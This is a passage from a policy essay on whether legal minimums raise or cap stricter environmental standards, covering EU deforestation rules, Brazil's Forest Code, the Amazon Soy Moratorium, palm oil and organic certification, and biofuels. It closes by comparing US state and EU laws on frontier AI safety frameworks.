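When the law firm Matheson published *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) on 2 December, the regulation was still due to apply from 30 December 2026. Ireland had proposed fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of a company's EU turnover, but its bill was still a draft. Three and a half years after the regulation entered into force, no importer had yet been required to pass its deforestation test. Wood kept its old legal minimum during the delay because the Timber Regulation remained in place, but the other six commodities had no equivalent European minimum.

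A 75 per cent cut in costs need not reduce protection by the same amount. If coffee passes from an importer to a roaster and then to a supermarket, and the importer's check is sound, making the roaster and supermarket repeat it does not protect the forest any further. The cut-off date and the definition of deforestation are also the same as in 2023.

The legality test has become easier to pass. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*, written before the review, called it one of the law's most complex burdens because importers might need permits, contracts with local communities and even court decisions from the producer country. Linklaters' *EU EUDR Simplification Report lands alongside updated Guidance and FAQs* explains that, under the new guidance, an importer can skip the in-depth assessment of local law if an initial look at public reports and country classifications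 shows no higher risk. This makes sense for Finnish pine, but it is riskier when a country looks safe overall and has one corrupt district.

### A second phase, or an admission of failure

Cashore and Stone argued that a first phase of tracking legal wood could make a stricter standard possible in a second. The Deforestation Regulation resembles that second phase. It still requires legality and adds further requirements. It uses the Timber Regulation's three-step due diligence. It applies to all firms selling in Europe, so an importer who does more to protect forests should not lose customers to one who does less. Its list of relevant laws extends to labour rights, human rights and the principle that indigenous peoples must give free, prior and informed consent.

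The law may already have changed practice in producer countries. The Commission cites a Forest Trends count of more than 60 government initiatives linked to compliance in at least 25 of these countries by February 2026. Ghana has mapped thousands of cocoa farms, and Honduras has shipped traceable coffee to Europe. These reforms came before anyone had to comply, as we would expect if a credible future floor raises practice. But the Commission is defending its own law, and it helped pay for many of the projects. Traceability systems also don't necessarily reduce deforestation, and the Commission's figure of 208,000 hectares of deforestation prevented each year is a forecast.

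There is a good case that Europe changed course because its legality rules had failed. The Commission's evaluation had found that the timber laws missed key aims, and the first phase was far from complete, since only Indonesia was issuing licences when legislators adopted the new regulation. Research cited in the Commission's review attributes about 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020 to the seven commodities, with cattle accounting for 2.4 million and wood for less than 0.7 million, so even a perfect check on timber would have missed most of it.

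An economic model of the timber programme, *The Due diligence system in the EU's Timber Regulation*, had also given little reason to expect legality checks to improve practice. It divided the world into five trading regions and calculated how the checks would affect the market share of sustainable timber. In the model, the programme gave no incentive for sustainable production worldwide, because it acted as a trade barrier that protected ordinary timber produced in Europe and North America. But the model treated FLEGT licences and sustainability certificates as equivalent, so it could not show whether one displaced the other.

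The new rule also drops the concession that brought producer governments into the first phase, which was to defer to their own forest law. The cut-off date now applies whatever that law permits. Europe raised the standard without waiting for a coalition of loggers and campaigners in producer countries to ask for it, and it skipped the legality phase for cattle, cocoa and the other farm products.

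The failure reading therefore better explains the timing and the change of method. The ratchet reading is right about the administration, since European authorities will have had nearly fourteen years of practice with due diligence on wood before they have to apply it to beef and coffee. This partly supports starting with a modest rule, but it doesn't show that the stricter rule needed the modest one. Europe might have moved sooner if it hadn't spent so long waiting for licences.

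### What became of the partnership agreements

The Deforestation Regulation repeals the Timber Regulation but leaves the partnership agreements and their licences in place. Ghana joined Indonesia in issuing these licences in 2025. By then, the Commission had proposed ending the agreement with Cameroon, where years of work had not produced a licensing system.

The countries that remain now get a smaller reward than they negotiated for. A licence used to exempt the importer from all due diligence. It now covers only one of three conditions, and the 2026 guidance has made that condition easier to meet without a licence. Suppose, using invented figures, that an importer spends $10 per cubic metre checking legality and $15 checking for deforestation. A licence now saves the importer $10 instead of the whole cost of due diligence. If lighter guidance cuts the legality check to $4 for everyone,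 the saving falls to $4. Raising the legal minimum can therefore weaken the incentive that supported the original one.

This is a problem for Overdevest and Zeitlin's "penalty default", which relied on making unlicensed wood harder to import than licensed wood. The records behind a licence should still help with the rest of the work, since a country that can trace a log to its stump can more easily supply coordinates. European officials could make more use of these records by accepting data from national tracking systems, but they would have to check that the data showed forest conversion as well as permits.

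### Brazil changed what counted as illegal

In 2012 Brazil, which had no partnership agreement with the EU, lowered its legal floor on a large scale by rewriting its forest law.

Brazil's Forest Code, which took its modern form in 1965, requires landowners to keep native vegetation on 80 per cent of their property in the forests of the Amazon and on 20 per cent in most of the rest of the country. Many owners ignored the requirement, and for decades the state rarely enforced it. In July 2008 a federal decree set out penalties for noncompliance, and farmers' representatives in Congress pressed for a new code.

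The 2012 code kept the percentages but gave owners who had cleared too much land before 22 July 2008, the date of the decree, a way to avoid their fines. It also excused small properties from restoring the missing forest. Suppose a small farm of 200 hectares in the Amazon had only 80 hectares of forest left by 2007. The old law required 160 hectares, but under the new one the 80 still standing in 2008 were enough. An auditor could therefore have failed the farm in 2011 and passed it in 2013, even if no forest had grown back.

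The geographer Britaldo Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated in *Cracking Brazil's Forest Code* (2014) that the reform cut the area owners had to restore from 50 million hectares to 21 million. They found that owners could still legally clear about 88 million hectares of native vegetation.

McDermott reasoned that enforcing a forest law gives producers a motive to weaken it, and what happened in Brazil fits this well. But the enforcement was domestic, so the case does not show that foreign legality checks have the same effect. Such checks could have done little here, because a European importer who asked only for legal goods would have had to accept the new definition of legal.

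But the 2012 code also created a national register in which owners must map their land and its vegetation, which made later violations easier to see. Brazil's Selo Verde system now combines farm registers with environmental data to monitor compliance with forest law. Cashore and Stone hoped that tracking built for a modest standard would remain in place and later support a stricter one. In Brazil, tracking improved while the standard fell. Under the Deforestation Regulation, European buyers could use such maps to refuse beef from land cleared after 2020, including land that the code allowed its owner to clear.

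### Indonesia's 2020 reversal

In February 2020 Indonesia's trade ministry issued a regulation that would have let exporters ship wood products without legality documents from late May. The ministry wanted to make exporting easier, and small furniture makers had long complained about the cost of the paperwork. The forestry ministry would still have run the SVLK, the verification system, but exporters would no longer have needed its documents to ship.

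Indonesian forest monitors protested, and the forestry ministry opposed the change. The EU objected that the change conflicted with the partnership agreement. If Indonesia had stopped controlling its exports, European governments would have had little reason to trust its licences, and importers could have lost their exemption from due diligence. The trade ministry withdrew the new rule in May, before it took effect.

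The outcome supports the idea that a legal minimum can resist loosening once other people depend on it. Europe's influence is harder to judge, because objections came from several sides within a few months. Europe bought only a small part of Indonesia's wood exports, so the threat of losing that market cannot have worked through volume alone. Indonesia had also spent more than a decade persuading foreign buyers that its timber was legal, and even companies that had paid for certificates stood to lose that reputation.

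The system then expanded. In 2021 the forestry ministry changed what the initials SVLK stand for, so that the system now verifies "legality and sustainability". According to the Commission's review, Indonesia is also adapting its national sustainability standards and building an integrated traceability system ahead of the Deforestation Regulation. This is closer than anything in Brazil to the ratchet that Cashore and Stone had in mind, but the change is smaller than the new name suggests. Companies in natural forest already faced a separate state standard for sustainable management, and part of the reform put existing tests under one name.

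Indonesia also loosened some of the law behind the audit. Its Job Creation Law of November 2020 removed a requirement to keep at least 30 per cent of each river basin or island as forest area. An auditor may therefore have checked more things in 2021 than in 2019, even though the country's forest law protected less.

### What made a floor hard to lower

In Indonesia, foreign buyers had accepted a particular document in exchange for a particular benefit, so dropping the document would clearly have meant losing the benefit. Brazil's legislators faced no such loss in 2012. The country exported a great deal of soy and beef, but no importing government had made access to its market depend on the Forest Code. Foreign demand for a country's goods does little to protect its forest law if buyers haven't said what they would do when the law changes.

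Buyers also have to be able to withdraw the benefit quickly. European authorities could return to ordinary due diligence on Indonesian wood without negotiating a new treaty. That threat is weaker now that a licence saves importers less work, and it will weaken further if exporters sell more to countries that don't require one.

Domestic groups mattered because they could see what was happening and had standing to object. Indonesia's system gave independent monitors a formal right to challenge audits, and its agreement with the EU gave them a way to raise complaints in Brussels too. The forestry ministry also had reason to defend the system it had built. Experienced environmental groups and scientists in Brazil campaigned hard against the new code, but they had no similar role in a trade agreement that the reform would have put at risk.

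These defences worked for the export check, a visible requirement that was due to end on a set date. They did not stop the Job Creation Law from reducing the protection the check was meant to enforce. The European cut-off date fills part of that gap because the Indonesian and Brazilian governments cannot move it. European legislators could, but their 2024 and 2025 amendments postponed the regulation's application and did not change the cut-off date.

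## Organic food, soy, biofuels and palm oil: when law or the market caps stricter standards

The companies that bought most of the Amazon's soy agreed on a cut-off date for deforestation seventeen years before the European Union adopted one. They refused soy from land cleared after that date, even where Brazilian law had allowed the clearing. They gave up the agreement in 2026, when a state law made them choose between it and their tax breaks. Palm oil companies in Indonesia had dropped a similar promise ten years earlier. American organic certifiers may not attach extra conditions to their own seals, and European fuel suppliers could satisfy the law on biofuels with whichever approved certificate was easiest to get.

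### The soy traders' agreement

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to forest clearing in the Amazon. By July, Brazil's associations of soy processors and grain exporters, whose members handled about 90 per cent of the Amazon's soy trade, had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. The associations kept renewing the ban, which became known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, and in 2016 they extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to 22 July 2008 to match the date in Brazil's new Forest Code, a law that pardoned much of the clearing done before then.

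A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks. Every year it commissioned maps of the soy fields and compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It then used the public land register to find out whose farm each field was on, and drew up a list of offenders that traders consulted before buying.

Gibbs, Rausch, Munger and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30 per cent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1 per cent, even though farmers had planted another 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring region of savanna and woodland that the moratorium did not cover, between 11 and 23 per cent of each year's soy expansion still replaced native vegetation.

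Farmers also seem to have taken the traders more seriously than the state. In Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally while the moratorium was in force, but the traders excluded only 115 for breaking it. Gibbs and colleagues explain that some of the gap arose because the traders checked only the land where soy was growing, so a farmer could illegally clear the next field for cattle and still sell them the soy.

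None of this shows how much forest the moratorium saved, because deforestation had started to fall before 2006 and Brazil was tightening its own enforcement in the same years. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch, Munger and colleagues, 2020) isolated the moratorium's effect by comparing land that could grow soy with land that could not, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after the agreement. In the Amazon, the annual rate of deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on unsuitable land. In the nearby Cerrado, where the moratorium did not apply, it fell by 0.42 points more on suitable land. The difference between the two regions is 0.56 points. The full model, which adjusts for other differences between places, puts the moratorium's effect at 0.66 points a year, give or take 0.32.

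That means 35 per cent less deforestation on suitable land than there would otherwise have been, which spared 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, with a margin of error of 9,000 either way. The researchers found no increase in clearing in the parts of the Cerrado closest to the Amazon, but they could not rule out that the moratorium had pushed some clearing further away.

The traders' sanction and the government's land register were each much less effective without the other. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant reduction in deforestation where the working group did not monitor and farms were not on the register. Where the group monitored and farms were registered, the annual deforestation rate fell by 1.53 percentage points.

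Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) describes a study that reached the opposite conclusion. Farm interests used it in court to argue that the moratorium had not reduced deforestation at all, but experts the journalists interviewed said its methods were flawed. The moratorium's critics do have a point about scale, since Heilmayr and colleagues themselves estimate that it explains only a quarter of the fall in deforestation on the Amazon's soy land between 2002 and 2016.

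### What the farmers objected to

Suppose a farmer owns 1,000 hectares in the Amazon, of which 850 are forest. The Forest Code requires him to keep 800 of them forested, so in 2015 he gets a permit, clears 50 hectares and plants soy there. This is legal, but the companies that buy nearly all the region's soy will not take his crop.

Rodrigo Bressane, the legal manager of Mato Grosso's farm federation, defended such farmers in AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026). He accepted that a company may choose its own suppliers, but objected that companies with most of the market had adopted the same requirement together, turning a private preference into a general rule, and that farmers had little part in writing it. According to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*, Justice Dias Toffoli of Brazil's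 Supreme Court called the moratorium a cartel and thought it hurt small and medium growers more than large ones. He also doubted that it protected the forest, since the owner could clear the same land for another crop.

The democratic objection to private standards applies here. A legislature had decided how much forest a landowner could clear, and a group of buyers, several of them foreign, had set the limit at zero. The reply that the farmer could sell elsewhere is weak when the group buys 90 per cent of the crop. That share is also a main reason the moratorium worked. If ten traders, each with a tenth of the market, had made separate promises and half had later dropped out, the farmer would have changed buyers.

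Farmers may not have lost much from the moratorium. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, compared soy markets inside the agreement with nearby ones outside it and found no systematic difference in the average price that farmers received. Most clearing after 2008 had broken the Forest Code anyway. They calculated that only about 739,000 hectares of land suitable for soy had been both legally cleared and off limits to the traders, largely on farms that don't grow soy. Soy farmers could already expand onto 1.7 million hectares of older cleared land on their own properties. Soy production in the Amazon grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School, an environmental institute at the University of California.

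One of these researchers, Cristiane Mazzetti, works for Greenpeace Brazil, and WWF-Switzerland helped pay for the research. Greenpeace Brazil and WWF-Brazil had both joined the court case to defend the moratorium. An average price is also a poor measure of the harm to the farmer with the 50 hectares, who lost the sale itself. Still, soy production more than tripled under the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with opponents' claim that it held back the whole region.

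### How Mato Grosso made the agreement too expensive

Mato Grosso grew 85 per cent of the Amazon's soy when Gibbs and colleagues did their research. In 2024 the state passed Law 12,709, which denies tax incentives and grants of public land to agricultural companies whose buying rules are stricter than environmental law. In the Supreme Court case *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025), the political parties challenging the law argued that it punished companies simply for trying to avoid goods from recently deforested land. Rondônia passed a similar law.

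Justice Flávio Dino suspended the Mato Grosso law on 26 December 2024. According to Toffoli's summary of that decision, Dino thought the law created unfair competition and used a tax rule for an improper purpose. Four months later, he partly reversed his decision and let the tax clause take effect from 1 January 2026. Fachin (2025) describes both decisions in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*.

The agreement's opponents had also turned to Brazil's competition authority, CADE. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) traces the case to a complaint from the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress, whose chairman is a soy producer. Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's account, adds that farm organisations complained too. They argued that the moratorium was a collective boycott. In August 2025, CADE's investigators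 opened proceedings against the two trade associations and about 30 companies, and ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay R$250,000 a day. A federal court lifted that order a few days later, and in November Dino froze every case on the moratorium until the Supreme Court could decide.

Traders began leaving the agreement before the decision. In the first days of 2026, just after the tax clause took effect, the soy processors' association, Abiove, told Mato Grosso that it and many of its members were withdrawing, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026). Abiove said individual companies could stay if they gave up the state's tax breaks. By July, the agreement's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

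On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the laws against it were constitutional. Dino reasoned that companies may buy as they like and that a state may attach conditions to its tax benefits. Five justices, including him, took this view, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais*. Only Edson Fachin, the court's president, thought that a state may not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment better. Toffoli and two others would have left the agreement's legality to CADE. According to Gazeta News' *Ambientalistas criticam decisão do STF sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026), the court added one protection, which is that a state can withdraw benefits only from the next tax year or, in some cases, after 90 days.

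CADE dropped its case in September without ruling on whether the agreement was a cartel. On 7 October it rejected a last appeal from Mato Grosso's soy growers and fined them R$250,000 for using the appeal to delay the proceedings. The traders could now revive the moratorium, but only at the same cost that had made them leave it. Abiove spoke of the moratorium in the past tense after the ruling, and the growers promised to fight any replacement, according to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). At the end of November, Garattoni's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (2026) still described the agreement as abandoned.

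Denying a tax break to companies that keep a commitment can end the commitment without a ban. Suppose a trader sells 2 million tonnes of soy a year and would lose a tax break of $3 a tonne, or $6 million, by staying in the moratorium. Customers who care about the moratorium buy 500,000 of those tonnes and would pay $5 more for each, or $2.5 million in total, so the trader leaves. It would stay if customers for 1.3 million tonnes would pay the same premium. Most of those customers would have to be outside Europe, since China is the largest buyer of Brazilian soy.

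The trader can also leave the moratorium, collect the tax break and still sell separate, deforestation-free cargoes to the customers who ask for them. Rausch and colleagues point out that this benefits the trader but does little for the forest, because soy from newly cleared land goes to the other customers. The European Deforestation Regulation could encourage this. Its cut-off date, the end of 2020, is also more than twelve years later than the traders' own, so soy they used to refuse could enter Europe if it was grown on land legally cleared between the two dates.

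The traders left their agreement because of a second law, meant to discourage companies from going beyond the Forest Code, and not because of the Code itself. Brazil already had that legal minimum when the traders made their agreement, and the two coexisted for almost twenty years. The state's satellite monitoring and land register made the stricter private rule workable.

Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the moratorium will lead to another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. They projected this from the earlier estimate of the moratorium's effect, and it is too soon to check. Most of the companies that left still have their own public promises to reduce deforestation. Foreign governments may also object. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision that provides the legal basis for a 25 per cent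 tariff on Brazil, reasoning that the law gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage by discouraging voluntary protection.

The soy industry would prefer to enforce the Forest Code more strictly. Federal prosecutors in the state of Pará already run the Green Grains Protocol, under which each trader checks its suppliers for illegal clearing and hires an auditor to examine a sample of its purchases. This could achieve a good deal, because up to a quarter of soy farms have illegal deforestation. But an owner who has broken the Forest Code can often come back into compliance later, and the law may change again. Under the moratorium, land cleared after July 2008 could never supply the signatories, so owners had much less to gain from clearing land and hoping for a pardon.

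### Palm oil in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesian officials had made the cartel argument a decade earlier. In 2014 several of the country's largest palm oil companies signed the Indonesia Palm Oil Pledge, promising not to clear carbon-rich forest, even where they held a permit, and to require the same of their suppliers. Ministers complained that small farmers could not comply and that companies were taking over the government's role. Indonesia's competition commission looked into whether the pledge was a cartel. The companies dissolved the pledge in mid-2016, saying that government policy had made it unnecessary. The government had broken up the joint promise, but several companies kept similar policies of their own.

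The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) has fared better. Growers, buyers and environmental groups founded this voluntary scheme in 2004, and it has certified plantations since 2008. Indonesia introduced a mandatory national standard, ISPO, in 2011, and the country's palm oil association left the RSPO that year to support it. ISPO mostly combines existing Indonesian legal requirements into a single audit. Malaysia followed with its own standard, MSPO, which was voluntary from 2015 and became mandatory in 2020.

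The national standards do not appear to have acted as a ceiling, since the RSPO's certified area grew after growers could get a cheaper certificate. By the RSPO's own count, it rose from about 1 million hectares worldwide in 2011 to around 2.5 million in 2014 and around 4 million in 2020. By then, ISPO covered about 5.5 million hectares, a little over a third of Indonesia's plantations, and MSPO covered most of Malaysia's. The RSPO also tightened its rules in 2018, when it banned new planting on peat and adopted a method for identifying forests that its members may not clear.

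A palm oil grower needs ISPO certification to satisfy the Indonesian government and RSPO certification to satisfy a European food manufacturer, and neither accepts the certificate the other requires. Indonesian timber exporters seem to have been in much the same position.

The RSPO's share of the world's palm oil has stayed at about a fifth since the mid-2010s, and for much of that time growers could sell only about half of their certified oil as certified. A grower who pays for a stricter audit and then sells half the oil at the ordinary price has little reason to certify another plantation. The national standards may have made this worse by giving buyers in India and China an official assurance to accept instead of the RSPO's. But those buyers showed little interest in the RSPO before ISPO existed, so weak demand explains the plateau at least as well as the national standards do.

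Certified area is also a poor measure of how much forest is protected. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson and colleagues, 2018) estimated that RSPO certification had reduced deforestation on participating plantations by about a third. But companies had mostly certified older plantations with little forest left. By 2015 the certified areas contained less than 1 per cent of the forest remaining inside Indonesia's palm plantations. Nearly all the rest belonged to growers outside the RSPO's scheme, and ISPO protects that forest only as far as Indonesian law does.

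### The American organic seal

Before 2002, "organic" meant different things on different American foods. Private certifiers and some states had their own standards, and shoppers who knew these standards could look for the seal of a strict one. In December 2000 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued a national rule intended to give consumers "consistent, uniform standards". The rule took full effect in October 2002.

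The national standard is a legal floor, because nobody may sell food as organic without meeting it (apart from some very small farms, which need not be certified). It also restricts certifiers. The current text, in eCFR's *General requirements for accreditation*, allows a certifier to have its own seal but not to require any farming practice beyond the national standard as a condition of using it. Suppose a certifier used to require that hens spend their days on grass. Once the department accredits that certifier, it must give the same seal to a farm that does only what federal law requires.

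The farmer can still keep hens on grass and say so on the carton, but has lost a familiar, independent way to prove it, and with it some of the reason to exceed the minimum. The rule does let a state government set stricter requirements if the federal department approves them, and certifiers in that state must then apply them. Drafters of American AI bills must also decide how much freedom to leave the states.

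In an early dispute over the rule, a Massachusetts certifier refused in 2002 to approve the Country Hen, an egg producer whose birds had access to a porch but not to the ground outside. The company appealed, and the department sided with it. Producers with very large henhouses could then offer porches too and sell their eggs under the same label as farms with pasture.

Farmers who disliked this built new labels on top of the federal one. The Real Organic Project, started by a group of farmers in 2018, certifies only farms that already have federal certification, and excludes crops grown without soil and animals kept in confinement. Regenerative Organic Certified, backed by the Rodale Institute and the companies Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's, adds requirements on soil, animal welfare and working conditions. Separate bodies own these standards, so the rule about certifiers' organic seals does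 not stop them from requiring more. The add-on labels suggest that stricter standards can get around the legal cap, but they took about sixteen years to appear. They also require farmers to go through a second check and shoppers to learn what a second label means.

The best argument for the rule is that it makes it easier to combine ingredients from farms that use different certifiers. If each certifier could insist on its own extra conditions, a bakery that buys flour, oil and raisins from three farms might have to find new suppliers or pay for its current ones to be inspected again. The federal rule requires certifiers to accept one another's decisions. A single standard probably made it much easier to sell organic food in ordinary supermarkets. The Organic Trade Association put American organic sales at less than $10 billion in 2002 and more than $60 billion in 2022, though nobody can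 tell how much of that growth would have happened anyway. If the average organic acre is better for soil and wildlife than the conventional acre it replaced, the growth could easily outweigh what the strictest farms lost.

The legal minimum has also risen. In 2010 the department required organic cattle, sheep and goats to graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30 per cent of their feed from pasture during the grazing season. It adopted stricter rules for the treatment of livestock and poultry in January 2017, but the next administration withdrew them in 2018 before they took effect. The department issued a new version in November 2023. Porches no longer count as outdoor space, and existing egg producers have until January 2029 to provide outdoor space that qualifies.

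The standard that a Massachusetts certifier tried to enforce in 2002 will bind the whole egg industry about 27 years later, if the rule survives until then. Supporters of a ratchet can count this as a success, and many large organic producers campaigned for the change, much as the California effect would predict. But for most of that time the certifier could not use its own seal to show customers the difference, and the industry had less evidence of what customers would pay for.

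### Biofuels and the easiest certificate

The European Union took nearly the opposite approach to biofuels and let private schemes compete. Under its Renewable Energy Directive of 2009, a biofuel counted towards national targets and qualified for subsidies only if it produced at least 35 per cent less greenhouse gas than fossil fuel, a figure that later rose. The crop also could not come from land that had been forest, wetland or other protected habitat in January 2008. Producers could prove they met both conditions with a certificate from any private scheme the European Commission had recognised. The Commission approved the first seven schemes in July 2011 and had approved about twenty by the end of 2015.

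The Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials (RSB), then called the Roundtable on Sustainable Biofuels, was among the first seven. It had brought together companies, campaigners, scientists and unions to write a standard that went much further than the directive. Applicants had to consider local food supplies, water rights and the consent of people with claims to the land. Its own global standard called for a 50 per cent saving in greenhouse gas emissions. But a tonne of biodiesel with an RSB certificate counted the same under the directive as a tonne with any other certificate.

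In an invented example, a biodiesel producer can choose between a certification scheme that costs €1 a tonne and takes two months, and a stricter one that costs €4 a tonne and takes eight. Fuel suppliers want a certificate only because the law requires one, so they pay the same for biodiesel certified under either scheme. For a producer selling 50,000 tonnes a year, the stricter scheme costs an extra €150,000 a year and brings in no extra revenue. Even a producer willing to meet the stricter standard may hesitate to pay for it while competitors don't.

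The market went to simpler schemes with close ties to industry. The largest was International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), which began in Germany with government support. French and German producers also set up their own schemes, 2BSvs and REDcert. By the mid-2010s, ISCC had issued thousands of certificates and the RSB a few dozen. Stefano Ponte, in *'Roundtabling' sustainability* (2014), argued that the RSB's inclusive and careful procedures were meant to give it legitimacy but had made it slow and complex, and that quicker, more commercial competitors overtook it. Philip Schleifer, in *Orchestrating sustainability* (2013), described the European arrangement as "orchestration", in which a public authority gets private bodies to do regulatory work for it. An authority that does this decides what the private bodies compete on. The directive had no binding social conditions,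 so schemes got no credit for protecting land rights.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in *The EU system for the certification of sustainable biofuels* (2016) that the system was not fully reliable. The Commission had recognised schemes without adequately checking whether biofuel production caused land conflicts, child labour or poor working conditions. Some schemes could not properly verify that fuel said to be made from waste, such as used cooking oil, really was. The Commission also did not supervise how schemes operated after it had recognised them. Land conflicts and labour conditions are matters above the legal minimum, but the other two findings mean that the easiest certificate to get may not have guaranteed even that minimum.

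It isn't clear that the law displaced anything, though. The RSB issued its first certificate in 2012, after the Commission had recognised it, so it had no established business to lose. Without the directive, Europe might have had hardly any certified biofuel. ISCC also included some social and environmental requirements that the directive did not, so the winner was not simply the scheme with the lowest standard. The RSB later found customers in aviation, where some airlines and fuel producers wanted a certificate that environmental groups respected. The United Nations aviation agency approved both the RSB and ISCC for its carbon scheme in 2020, which put the two in competition again.

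Auditors also compete for clients, even under a strict written standard. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2015) that auditors working under the RSPO had missed or covered up violations on palm plantations. As with Indonesian timber, the audited company hires the auditor, so an auditor known for finding problems may lose clients.

The American organic rule has several defences against this. Certifiers must turn away farms in which they have a financial interest, and the person who decides on a certificate cannot be the one who inspected the farm. Each inspector must carry out an observed inspection at least once every three years. Certifiers may charge only the fees they have filed with the government. USDA guidance also forbids them to advise an applicant on how to overcome a specific obstacle to certification, so that they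 cannot sell a solution and then approve it. A farmer can still look for the most lenient certifier, as egg producers who gave their hens porches had reason to do while certifiers disagreed about whether a porch counted as "outdoors".

The EU tightened supervision after the auditors' report. A 2018 directive required national authorities to supervise the firms that inspect biofuel producers, and in 2022 the Commission set common rules for how all recognised schemes audit. These changes make it harder for a scheme to win clients by checking less, but they give producers no new reason to choose a scheme that requires more.

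## What frontier AI laws require, who checks it, and whether stricter rules survive

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the European Union has one that covers more models and more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all such laws and bills give developers the same four duties. They must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous abilities and take measures against the risks they find. The laws differ more on who decides how safe is safe enough and who checks compliance.

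| Law | What the developer must do | Who sets the level of safety | Who checks | How the requirements change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | The developer | State officials; outside audits are optional | The legislature amends the law; the developer revises its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer | A new state office; outside audits are optional | The legislature amends the law; the office issues regulations; the developer revises its framework |
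| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The legislature amends the law; the developer revises its framework |
| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | The developer proposes it; the European Commission can object | The Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | EU legislators amend the Act; the AI Office organises reviews of the code |

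### The three state laws

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must describe in a framework how they test for dangerous abilities, decide whether to release a model, and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. They must then follow the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about compliance.

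The company must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. If a change is significant, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act is much the same but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

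Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation until opponents got it removed, and that California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Both states settled for asking developers to disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. Illinois legislators passed the stronger requirement less than a year after California dropped it, and a Michigan bill also contains one. This is some evidence that requirements are ratcheting up from state to state, though this has happened only once and no Illinois developer has yet had to hire an auditor.

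### Developers write the standard themselves

These state laws require a developer to publish and follow its own framework, but they do not set a level of safety the framework must reach.

Suppose two developers sell equally capable models. The first promises extra safeguards once a model can give a biology student useful help with making a pathogen, and the second only once a model can guide a complete novice through every step. Both publish their thresholds, run their tests and keep their promises, so both comply with California's law, even if the second sells its model for a year with safeguards that the first would consider too weak. Both would also pass the Illinois audit if it only compares a company's conduct with its own framework.

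An AI developer can make its own test easier by rewriting its framework and publishing an explanation. In the timber trade, auditors check sawmills against the law, so a sawmill that wants an easier test has to lobby the government.

There are reasons to let developers set their own thresholds. Nobody has established exactly when a model becomes dangerous, and most of the people who could work it out are employed by the developers. A threshold that legislators set in 2025 might already look wrong. Publication also lets outsiders compare developers, and SB 53 requires each developer to explain how its framework takes account of standards and industry best practice. A developer with a laxer threshold would have to defend it in public, but would not have to tighten it.

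Legislators have tried to require adequate safety. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omitted this prohibition. CSIS concluded that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

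That is close to what critics of legal minimums fear, because leading companies that already meet the floor have little reason to campaign for a higher one. Still, the laws let the state sue a company that breaks its compliance framework, whereas a company that breaks a purely voluntary promise usually risks only its reputation.

### Does any law require adequate safety?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. This is true of the three state laws, but it is wrong, or at least too sweeping, if the claim includes Europe.

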